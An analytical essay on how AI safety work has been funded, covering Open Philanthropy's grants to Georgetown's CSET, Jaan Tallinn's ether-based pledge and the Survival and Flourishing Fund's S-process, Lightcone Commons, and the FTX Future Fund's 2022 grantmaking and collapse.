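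In January 2021 the centre received another $8 million, according to Good Ventures. In August Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, with Muehlhauser again as investigator. Both grants were for general support, so the centre could spend the money as it chose. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the August grant as $42 million and said it would keep the centre running through 2025.

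By the time of that report, Matheny had left and Dewey Murdick, the centre's former head of data science, was director. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider if Matheny left, but after he did, it gave about $13 million a year, up from $11 million under the original grant. It may have reconsidered and found the centre strong enough without him. The renewal suggests, at least, that its case for funding the centre had come to rest on the institution rather than on one leader.

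Murdick called the first grant a risk and the renewal a "validation". The centre had produced more than 120 reports by then, but a funder's decision to renew a grant is weak evidence that the first grant was a good decision, particularly when the same officer investigated both. Influence on policy would be better evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner said the centre's research in 2019 had identified chip-making equipment as something few countries could supply, and that the United States later restricted sales of it to China. The interviewer thought the centre was one of several groups whose work had contributed to the controls. Neither speaker tried to estimate what would have happened without the centre. 80,000 Hours has also received money from Open Philanthropy, as its hosts disclosed in 2019.

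Toner argued that the controls gave America and its allies a strategic advantage without antagonising China much. But Open Philanthropy had made the grant partly because it feared that officials pursued technological superiority too single-mindedly. The controls might help AI safety by slowing a rival and so reducing the pressure to race, or they might harm it by strengthening the attitude that the grant was meant to moderate.

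### How much of a grantee's budget to supply

Open Philanthropy usually hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's budget, as it had said when it funded OpenAI. Besides the risk of dependence, it had other reasons to leave room for other funders. If another foundation would have paid for a project, Open Philanthropy's money would only make the work happen a little sooner. If that foundation had turned the project down, it might have had a good reason. Karnofsky therefore advised officers to get to know the other funders in their field and to be wary of grants that suited those funders better.

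Toner described how an officer could test this by offering part of the money and seeing if other funders supplied the rest. If they did, Open Philanthropy had not needed to pay for the whole project. But if the officer guesses wrong, the applicant starts late or with too few staff.

In his 2015 post on starting organisations, Karnofsky wrote that young nonprofits very often survive or fail depending on what their major funders prefer, because they cannot grow slowly on sales as a company can. He was explaining why funders create so many nonprofits, but his point is also a reason for several funders to share the cost, so that a nonprofit does not depend on one.

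Neither Toner's account nor Karnofsky's set a percentage, so the preference for sharing funding with other donors was more a habit than a rule. Open Philanthropy followed it most closely when other donors were already giving. It added about $1 million to Musk's much larger gift to the Future of Life Institute, and its first grant to MIRI made up at most 22% of MIRI's contributions that year.

Open Philanthropy's three grants to the centre at Georgetown came to $101.9 million. The centre also had money from the Public Interest Technology University Network and the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million over three years from March 2022 for the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity. If that were the only other money, Open Philanthropy's share would be 97%. The true share is lower, because Hewlett and the network had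 already given something by 2021, but other donors would have needed to give more than $11 million in total to bring it below 90%.

When a funder helps create an organisation, it is hard to limit the organisation's dependence on that funder, since a new organisation has no other donors. Open Philanthropy's five-year commitment eased the problem by giving the centre time to find some. But Open Philanthropy increased its yearly support in 2021, and the Hewlett grant of March 2022 provided only about $1 million a year, for one programme. If Open Philanthropy had left in 2024, when the original five years ended, the Hewlett grant would have replaced less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy had been paying.

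### One officer's yes and no

An officer at Open Philanthropy could not create an organisation alone, but could strongly recommend a project to the few people who controlled most of the field's money. A grant as large as Georgetown's needed senior approval, which it won in large part because of Matheny's reputation. Officers could make bolder choices with the 10% of their portfolios that did not require them to persuade senior staff, though basic checks still applied.

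Small grants could also matter, because many later successes began with very little. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the example of the training programme MATS, which was a student side project when it received $250,000 in 2019. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that many of the organisation's best grants became possible only after staff recruited a founder or in effect incubated a group. The grantmaker chose which successes to describe, and Berger did not say how many founders its staff recruited for projects that failed. He also warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who fill places in the funder's plan.

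Program officers could reject a grant more easily than they could make one. By Toner's account, the officer decided whether to pursue an opportunity and needed no one's agreement to drop it at the start, while a grant needed senior staff's approval at least once and usually twice. Mistaken rejections were harder to catch than mistaken grants, because senior staff had no write-up to review when an officer ignored a good opportunity.

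How much a refusal hurt an organisation depended on who else would fund it. MIRI survived Karnofsky's public criticism and the lack of an Open Philanthropy grant until 2016 because Thiel, Tallinn and hundreds of smaller donors supported it. OpenAI did not receive a second grant from Open Philanthropy after its three-year grant ended, and it grew much larger with money from Microsoft. A sceptical grantmaker could not close either organisation, but MIRI had its own following and OpenAI had something to sell to investors.

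If Muehlhauser had advised against renewing CSET's funding in August 2021, the centre would still have had its original grant, which was due to last until early 2024. It would have had more than two years to persuade other foundations, with the backing of a respected university and a record of published work. It might eventually have closed, but it seems at least as likely that it would have shrunk. A young group with a one-year grant and no university behind it would have had a few months to replace the money.

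Nobody can count the groups that never started because a program officer was not interested, since grants databases do not record failed applications or ideas that founders dropped after a discouraging conversation. The surviving grantees show that an officer's support could help build an organisation, but not how many others would have done as well with the same money.

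## Jaan Tallinn's giving and the S-process

An applicant to Open Philanthropy usually had to persuade one program officer and then that officer's superiors. Since 2019, Jaan Tallinn, the field's other long-standing large donor, has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where several recommenders judge the same applications and strong support from one can be enough to win a grant. But most of SFF's money has come from Tallinn, so its grantees have depended on his wealth and how much he chose to give.

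### A pledge in ether

Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. He set the least he would give in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rather than in dollars:

minimum for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of one ether during that year

The minimum for 2024 was $42 million (20,000 × $2,100), since ether never fell below $2,100 that year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and grantmaking software. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) covered a year when ether's lowest price was only about a third as high.

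| Year | Lowest ether price | Pledge | Given | Given ÷ pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $51 million | 1.2 |

Tallinn's 2021 gifts include $1.9 million for organisations that make grants themselves. He thought some of that should perhaps not count towards his pledge, but he had exceeded the pledge without it.

If ether had fallen to $1,050 at some point in 2024, Tallinn's pledge would have halved to $21 million. His actual gifts might have fallen by less, because he usually gave more than he pledged and had other assets, including an early investment in the AI company Anthropic. But if he had still given 1.2 times the pledge, his grants would have dropped by about $25 million, which is more than SFF distributed in all its 2024 rounds.

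Using the year's lowest price protected the donor, since selling 20,000 ether on any day of the year would have raised enough to keep the promise. Grantees bore the risk instead, because one bad week could halve the promised minimum for the whole year even if the price recovered. Other early donors, such as Jed McCaleb, had also made their money in cryptocurrency, so a crash could shrink several sources of funding at once.

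The pledge ended with 2024, and Tallinn announced no new one when he reported on it. By then he had promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, which later recommended more than three times that amount. When a reader asked if he had a plan for giving away the rest, Tallinn (2025) replied "no plan". He was unsure how soon powerful AI would arrive, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what he should spend it on. Grantees can expect more money from him, but there is no longer a formula that sets a minimum.

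### How the S-process allocates money

Tallinn developed SFF's procedure with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation. The funders first agree on a group of recommenders, originally six, and twelve in both 2024 and 2025. Each recommender reads applications. For each applicant they assess, they draw a value curve that shows how much good they think an extra dollar would do once the applicant has a given sum.

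According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the software then lets the recommenders take turns, and on each turn it sends some money wherever the next dollar has the highest value on that recommender's curves. The recommenders look at the resulting table of grants, vote on which applicants to discuss, argue about them and redraw their curves. They repeat this until their last meeting. Meanwhile the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. He can adjust the final sums and make grants that the process did not recommend.

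An invented example shows the effect of taking turns. Tallinn has $3 million to give and two recommenders, Ada and Ben, whom he trusts equally. Each directs $1.5 million in steps of $0.5 million. They have scored the value of giving each applicant a first $0.5 million, a second, and so on.

| Applicant | Ada's scores, step by step | Ben's scores, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 9, 7, 5 | 7, 6, 5, 4 |
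| Policy group | 8, 6, 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Theory project | 0 | 8, 7, 2 |

Ada goes first and funds the laboratory's first step, which she scores at 10. Ben scores the laboratory's second step and the policy group's first at only 6 each, so he funds the theory project's first step, which he scores at 8. Ada then funds the laboratory's second step (9), and Ben funds the theory project's second (7). Ada next chooses the policy group's first step (8) over the laboratory's third (7). Ben, who sees little use for more theory, finishes by funding the laboratory's third step (5).

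The laboratory receives $1.5 million, the theory project $1 million and the policy group $0.5 million. Ada thinks the theory project is worthless but cannot block it. If the two had averaged their scores, the theory project's first step would have scored only 4, and the six best steps would all have belonged to the other two applicants. The laboratory would have received $2 million, the policy group $1 million and the theory project nothing.

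Ben could not have gained influence by multiplying all his scores by ten, since only his own ranking determines where the money he directs goes. How much Tallinn trusts him matters much more. If Tallinn let Ben direct only $0.5 million and Ada the rest, the theory project would get $0.5 million, and if he gave Ben nothing to direct, it would get nothing.

SFF deliberately designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, for much the same reason that Karnofsky wanted program officers to make bets their colleagues might not share. Both approaches can therefore fund a bad project that only one person likes. Recommenders who object can publicly disown a grant, but this does not stop it. In 2025 at least two of them disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation remained on the list.

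Published results fit the theory, but they group recommenders into tracks and so rarely show who backed a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 organisations, 36 of which received their whole recommendation from just one of three tracks. Some of these probably had a single supporter, but others may have had several within one track, or supporters in other tracks who saw no need to add money.

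In 2024 SFF also added a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. This helps applicants that many recommenders like but none strongly favors. The simulated recommender directed about a tenth of the money in 2025. That year FAR.AI received $676,000 from it and $243,000 from the three tracks combined.

### The rounds from 2019 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcement for 2025 give the total for every round. The table adds up these totals by year.

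| Year | SFF's estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 (two rounds) | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 (two rounds) | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 (two rounds) | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 (two rounds) | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 (two rounds) | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 (one round) | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |

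These rounds total about $146 million. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round with its own recommenders. Tallinn was also its largest funder. The 2024 figure includes $4.1 million for hardware built into AI chips that could enforce rules about how the chips are used.

Since 2023, SFF's funding totals have been well above its estimates. This benefits applicants but leaves them unable to predict how much money they are competing for.

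SFF has sometimes had funders besides Tallinn. McCaleb joined him in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021), and the second round that year had three funders. In the second half of 2023, the other funder was the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. It supplied about $1.5 million of the $9.2 million that SFF's own recommenders allocated, so the effective number of funders was about 1.4. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024 and 2025.

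The grants are numerous and mostly small. The late-2023 list has more than 110 recipients, including individuals who received a few thousand dollars. The largest recommendation in 2024 was $1.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The largest in 2025 was $2.0 million, or 6% of the round, for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The AI Policy Institute and MIRI followed with $1.6 million each.

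*SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) estimates that 86% of the money SFF recommended that year was for AI and 7% for biosecurity. The estimate is rough, since it is based on a brief look at the websites of the 89 recommended organisations, with each assigned to at most two causes. But it is precise enough to show that the unusual grants for which SFF is known, such as one for longevity research, make up a small part of the total.

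#### Speculation Grants

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group about to run out of money. SFF makes faster grants through its 40 or so regrantors, whom it calls speculators. Most applicants a speculator approves receive the money within a month. SFF deducts the early grant from whatever the main round later recommends, and the applicant keeps the full early grant if the round recommends less.

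Speculators can therefore commit Tallinn to giving more than his recommenders would have chosen. In the 2024 round, a laboratory at the Australian National University had already received $480,000 from speculators when the recommenders valued its work at $32,000. Across the whole round, the excess came to only $0.85 million of $19.9 million.

The speculators have more influence as gatekeepers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees consideration in a round only to applications that a speculator has funded, and over 95% of the applications in past rounds had received such funding. A recommender can add an application without it, but rarely does. Any one of the 40 speculators can fund an application, so an unusual project has many chances to be considered. But Tallinn or an SFF adviser chose every speculator, and speculators are supposed to weigh Tallinn's published priorities alongside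 their own reasoning.

#### The 2025 matching experiment

In 2025 Tallinn offered part of the money as matching pledges, which he would pay only if the organisation also raised money elsewhere. He said that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested" and that he wanted to help applicants raise money more widely. Taking part was optional, but the algorithm gave participating applicants a better score because it counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect.

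Twenty-nine organisations received matching pledges worth $8.8 million, a quarter of the round, and each chose its own matching rate. MIRI chose one dollar from Tallinn for each dollar from outside, so it had to raise $1.39 million by the end of 2025 to claim its full pledge. FAR.AI chose 25 cents per dollar and needed $2.9 million to claim $719,000. The 29 groups would have had to raise about $15.4 million in total to claim every pledge in full.

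That sum overstates how much new money the scheme could attract. Four organisations that chose the 25-cent rate account for $9.1 million of it, and a group picks that rate when it already expects to raise a lot. FAR.AI, which had $30 million in commitments, would probably have met its target without a match. The pledge was a better test for small groups with few other donors, but they also had the most to lose if they failed.

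#### The 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organisers hoped to reach groups that SFF had not usually funded. When SFF announced the rounds, Tallinn was the only funder, but Moskovitz later supplied just under half of the money for the main one.

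The number of applications has grown faster than the time available to judge them. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a recommender four times, reported that more than 200 applications remained after the first filter in the 2026 round. SFF asks its recommenders for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, sometimes several times as much, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though he remained positive about it overall. Others dispute whether part-time recommenders can do the job at all.

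### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) opened the same kind of procedure to other donors, inviting anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to take part in a funding round every three months. Donors can rank projects themselves, rank the evaluators they trust, or bring their own evaluators. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant.

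Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. The 2% fee pays for work that many grantmakers struggle to staff, but it also rewards evaluators for winning over donors, which is a different skill from choosing good projects. Habryka dropped several of SFF's rules, so applicants do not need a Speculation Grant, evaluators may ignore subjects they do not know, and matching pledges get no special boost.

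Before the first round Habryka published a tentative list of funders:

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and $2 million |
| Long Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $0.3 million together |

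If all of them gave these amounts, the effective number of funders would be about 4, compared with 1 for SFF in 2025. The figure of 4 may be slightly too high. Caleb Parikh runs both of the funds on the list and is also an evaluator, and both funds have received grants through SFF, so some of their money may originally have come from Tallinn. Counting the two funds as one would still give 3.8.

Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million and to announce its recommendations around 23 October 2026. The list records intentions, which donors could change until they locked in their final amounts. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the other donors, which gave them a reason to stay.

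### How many people decide

SFF's twelve recommenders did not have equal influence in 2025. The three on the Freedom Track, which SFF set up to find ways AI could strengthen human freedom, directed $14.0 million, compared with the $2–4 million SFF had expected. The six on the Main Track directed $15.0 million, and the three on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Even if the members of each track had equal shares, the effective number of deciders would be at most about 9.6. That is still far more deciders than an applicant to Open Philanthropy usually faced.

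Tallinn probably caused much of this imbalance, because he decides how much to defer to each recommender. His choice may have been good if the Freedom Track found better projects. But outsiders can't tell how often he changes the recommenders' conclusions, because the published sums combine their judgements with his.

In one publicly known decision, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the late 2023 round, without waiting for the result. The S-process later produced a recommendation of $223,000 for the group. Tallinn and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so Tallinn knew more about him than most recommenders did but also had more reason to be partial.

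Tallinn also does much of his giving outside these rounds, which distributed $24.0 million in 2024, less than half of the $51 million he reported for that year. The comparison is inexact because some grants from one year's round are paid in the next. But he had already written in 2022 that the S-process alone could not handle the sums he might have to give if the price of ether stayed high.

The recommenders are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Tallinn has said he funds so much work in America because, when he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area or Oxford, and he found his collaborators there. Many recommenders still come from the same circles as the applicants. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a recommender in 2025, when MIRI received the third-largest recommendation, though nearly all of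 that money came from a track he was not on. At Lightcone Commons, Habryka personally selects all the evaluators except those donors bring.

The S-process works best for applicants whose projects fall within Tallinn's interests but seem odd to most people who share those interests. Such applicants need only one enthusiastic speculator and one enthusiastic recommender, and if the speculators and recommenders change from year to year, rejected applicants can try again with new ones. The process is much less useful to applicants whose subject Tallinn doesn't want to fund, because he approves the people who judge applications and decides how much they can spend.

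The S-process cannot protect grantees if Tallinn stops giving. SFF has tried to reduce this risk by publishing lists for other donors, such as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), that show where its recommenders would have put more money. Donors who follow these lists make grantees less dependent on Tallinn, but also give the same twelve recommenders influence over more of the field's money.

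## How the FTX Future Fund gave money in 2022

Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had been the field's main funders for several years when the FTX Future Fund joined them at the end of February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, more than five times what SFF distributed that year, and to let more than a hundred outsiders choose some of the grants. All the money came from people who had made their fortunes at one cryptocurrency business.

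### Source, budget and team

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund (2022) said at its launch that he had set out at age 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all to charity. He was the main donor to the FTX Foundation, which included the fund. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All three held senior jobs at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund did not disclose its endowment, according to a press digest by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

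The fund thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion in 2022. Its interests included AI safety, biological threats, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. It particularly wanted "massively scalable" projects, those that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year well.

The fund started with a team of four, so even its lower target meant giving away $25 million a year per person. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal philosopher, worked with him, and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, advised them. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Aschenbrenner "a driving force" behind the fund. Avital Balwit had joined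 by June.

### Three ways of choosing grants

The fund used 2022 to test ways of giving away large sums. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported the first results, covering 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $26–27 million | $73 million |
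| Average | $185,000 | $380,000 | $2.9 million |
| AI grants | 60, worth $11 million | 15, worth $5 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| Usual time to a decision | Under 72 hours | About two weeks | Not reported |

#### The open call

The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. First reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored at least six, and the fund accepted 18% of those. They made up roughly 60 of the 69 winners, so applications with lower first scores were rarely accepted. About 12% of applications took longer than two weeks to process, some of them much longer.

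The largest AI grant the fund highlighted from the call was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a Cornell University mathematician, to work on alignment theory with his students. Beckstead's team had hoped to attract technology founders who sympathised with its aims but did not yet work on them. Few applied, and most of the good applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that started small and could grow. The call took about twice as much of the team's time as planned, and the fund did not intend to repeat it soon.

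One reader pointed out that three weeks was too short for people with full-time jobs and no links to the community to think of a project and write it up. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The disappointing response may therefore reflect how the fund advertised the call rather than a shortage of outside founders.

#### Regranting

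The FTX Future Fund explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. The program began with about 20 regrantors and expanded in April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund set aside over $100 million for a trial until the autumn. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a simpler form but had no budget of their own.

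A regrantor found a project and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and normally approved it within three days. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started. It also topped up the budgets of regrantors whose choices it liked. This encouraged regrantors to find good projects early, but also to predict what Beckstead's team would like.

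By mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. Most regrants were small, but eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million. The largest share of that AI money may have gone to the research group Ought, which received $5 million to build an AI research assistant. If the fund counted that grant under AI, as its description suggests, Ought received nearly half of all the AI money that regrantors gave out.

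The team liked regranting best of its funding channels. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the fund would not otherwise have known of most of the projects. But the team also thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. So only about $6 million went to projects that depended on a regrantor's judgement differing from the staff's. For the rest, the regrantors contributed their knowledge of whom to fund, which may be very useful to a team of five.

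#### Staff-led grants

Beckstead's team chose the other 25 grants and investments itself, and these made up 55% of the money. The largest were $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to grant to others, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million.

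The team had expected these grants to be fairly good but thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and it found no reason to change its mind. More than half of the money therefore went through the channel where the fund expected its choices to make the least difference.

### How much the fund gave

The $132 million figure is the best documented because it comes with a breakdown by channel, size and subject. It counts money approved rather than money paid, and some grants were due in instalments over several years. It also includes investments, such as the one in HelixNano, that could in theory have earned a profit.

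*How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (ben.smith, 2022) is an online request for the fund's deleted records, posted after the collapse. In reply, Marcus Abramovitch added up the grants and reached $132,745,920. This matches the June total, probably because the public lists contained few grants made after June rather than because the fund stopped giving then.

By 1 September the fund had committed over $160 million. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a brief on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, treated this as the staff's share alone and added more than $50 million from regrantors. Either total is consistent with the June report. In June the fund expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought the overall total to $157 million. But staff had also approved about $100 million in the first 15 weeks,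 so they could have approved another $60 million in the next 11. The fund therefore committed at least about $160 million, and possibly $210 million. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts the lifetime total at around $100 million, which is too low for commitments but might be closer to what recipients were paid.

In June the fund counted 76 AI grants worth $20 million, or 15% of its money, less than it gave to effective altruism ($34 million) or biological risk ($30 million). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases, estimates that the AI total had reached $32 million by August, though some of that money may never have reached grantees. Even so, $32 million in about five months was far more than the $18.1 million SFF gave to all causes in all of 2022.

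The narrow AI total leaves out some money that helped AI safety indirectly. The fund's grants to student groups, conferences and the LessWrong forum probably brought people into AI safety work, but they also served other causes, and no record shows what share to count toward AI safety.

### The investment in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, the Amodei siblings' company, for which it received shares. The money came from Bankman-Fried's businesses, not from the Future Fund, and it helped pay for a company that builds advanced AI systems as well as studying their safety.

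Press totals often combine grants with the investment in Anthropic. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, repeats a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Subtracting the Anthropic investment leaves about $30 million, which matches the article's figure for the fund's AI safety money. Fortune (2022) similarly called Bankman-Fried a major donor both to AI safety and to projects building extremely powerful AI, although the Anthropic money bought shares and was not a donation.

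Counting the $500 million investment in Anthropic as AI safety funding would make FTX look like the dominant funder of 2022, with 94% of its contribution going to one company. Without it, the Future Fund gave more to AI safety than SFF did, but less than its publicity implied. The investment still matters for independence because Moskovitz and Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic, so by mid-2022 people behind all three of the field's biggest sources of grants had a financial interest in the same AI company.

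### What supporters and critics thought at the time

Supporters mostly praised the fund for making people more ambitious. One regrantor reported becoming "much less complacent" and starting to ask how to make a good project happen when nobody was working on it. They also said that a first grant had led someone from the startup world to found a nonprofit. Beckstead's team had given the regrantors their budgets and chose which remarks to publish, so the praise is better evidence of what the fund hoped to achieve than of how often it succeeded.

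The fund's speed changed at least one career. A regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, on the treaty banning biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm whose offer was about to expire. He would probably have taken the law firm's offer if the fund had spent one to three months investigating.

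The fund also intended to raise pay, naming "increased compensation" among the ways it might draw professionals away from their current work. One regrant of $37,500 supported one person's AI safety research for three months, or $150,000 a year if it was all salary. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. These examples show that the fund could pay well, but not whether it raised salaries across the field.

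Before the collapse, critics focused on how the fund chose its grantees. In a comment on the launch announcement, one reader worried that a small team judging many short proposals quickly would rely on reputation. The reader feared this would favour established people at elite universities or well-known effective altruist organisations, and that outsiders would stop applying.

The fund kept its regrantors' names private, and readers disagreed about whether it should. One wanted a searchable list, so that applicants could find a regrantor interested in their subject. Others replied that applicants would flatter regrantors or tailor projects to whichever one was easiest to persuade, and that this regrantor could then fund something harmful on their own. Even a reader who preferred privacy admitted that it made favouritism easier and accountability weaker. He had accepted these drawbacks because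 strangers could apply through the open call, but by then the fund had suspended it.

Another reader asked how the fund would learn whether its grants worked. He suggested comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones years later. This would have measured counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. The fund had started by randomly assigning some people to different versions of the regranting programme. It planned a fuller review in October, a month before FTX went bankrupt.

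University administrators asked basic questions about the donor. State law and university rules required an office at the University of California, Irvine, to confirm that the FTX Foundation was a tax-exempt charity, and the office wrote that it could not. Staff at other universities asked for the foundation's address, full name and legal status. They needed this information to process applications, and nothing suggests that they suspected fraud. The readers who discussed the June report did not ask how secure the money was.

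### Compared with Open Philanthropy

The Future Fund let far more people start grants than Open Philanthropy did. Regrantors started 64% of the grants in the June report but directed only 23% of the money. The fund's team chose the rest, with advice from outside reviewers, and could also refuse any regrant.

The hundred regrantors did little to reduce concentration, as measured by the effective number of deciders. If the team made its choices together and 50 active regrantors shared the other 23% equally, the squared shares add up to about 0.59, which gives 1.7 effective deciders. If the five team members had each independently controlled an equal part of the team's share, the figure would be about 8.5. SFF's twelve recommenders in 2025 came to at most 9.6, so the Future Fund, with more than a hundred regrantors, was probably no less concentrated than SFF's process.

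The two funders also approached grantmaking in similar ways. Beckstead's team described its staff-led grants as continuous with his work at Open Philanthropy, thanked colleagues there for their help, and copied its 10% limit on universities' overhead charges. A group that Open Philanthropy had turned down could now apply to the Future Fund, but Beckstead, who ran it, had helped set Open Philanthropy's priorities. Regrantors offered a more independent second opinion, at least for small sums.

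Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund each relied on a single source of money. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz. The Future Fund named four donors, but they counted as one independent source because they had all earned their money at FTX and Alameda, and the failure of those firms would ruin them all.

The Future Fund gave the field a source of money independent of Moskovitz's, which depended on Facebook's share price. It gave less protection against a fall in cryptocurrency prices. Tallinn had tied his pledge to the price of ether, so the same crash could reduce both his giving and the Future Fund's.

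Regranting could not protect grantees from this risk. Whether a regrantor had chosen them, as with one student, or the staff had, as with the Centre for Effective Altruism, they depended on FTX for any instalment still due. On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the team resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

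## What the FTX collapse did to grantees, 2022 to 2024

The crisis that ended the Future Fund lasted little more than a week. Early in November 2022, a leaked balance sheet revealed the weak finances of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In *Not just one bad apple*, Molly White describes how Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, tweeted that Binance would sell its holdings of FTT, a token issued by FTX, then offered to buy FTX and soon withdrew the offer. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not repay them because Bankman-Fried had used their money to fund Alameda's bets. White thinks Zhao hoped to sink FTX but doubts that tweets alone could have ruined a sound company.

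FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November. The Future Fund's team had probably resigned the day before, since Fortune (2022) dates the resignation to Thursday, though the news spread on the day of the filing. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the businesses that had funded the grants. They expected the fund to break many of its commitments. They could offer only an email address, where they would answer questions as private individuals.

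Some grantees were still waiting for money they had counted on. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, which summarises reporting by Reuters, mentions a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science who had to drop out of Cambridge because his grant never came. Others had received their money, some of whom had already spent it, and had to find out whether FTX's creditors could demand it back.

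### How a bankrupt donor's gifts become debts

When an American company goes bankrupt, its managers or a trustee gather what it owns, known as the estate, and divide it among the people it owes. A clawback is the estate's legal demand that someone return money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. Without clawbacks, a failing company could pay its friends or give its money away and leave its other creditors with less.

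The Deep Dive mentions only the best-known rule, which covers the 90 days before the filing, in FTX's case from 13 August 2022. The rule mainly concerns debts. If a company pays one creditor in full just before it fails, the estate can take back the payment and share it among all the creditors. An instalment of a promised grant might count as such a payment. But many Future Fund grants dated from the spring, and this rule would not have covered a grantee that had received all its money by July.

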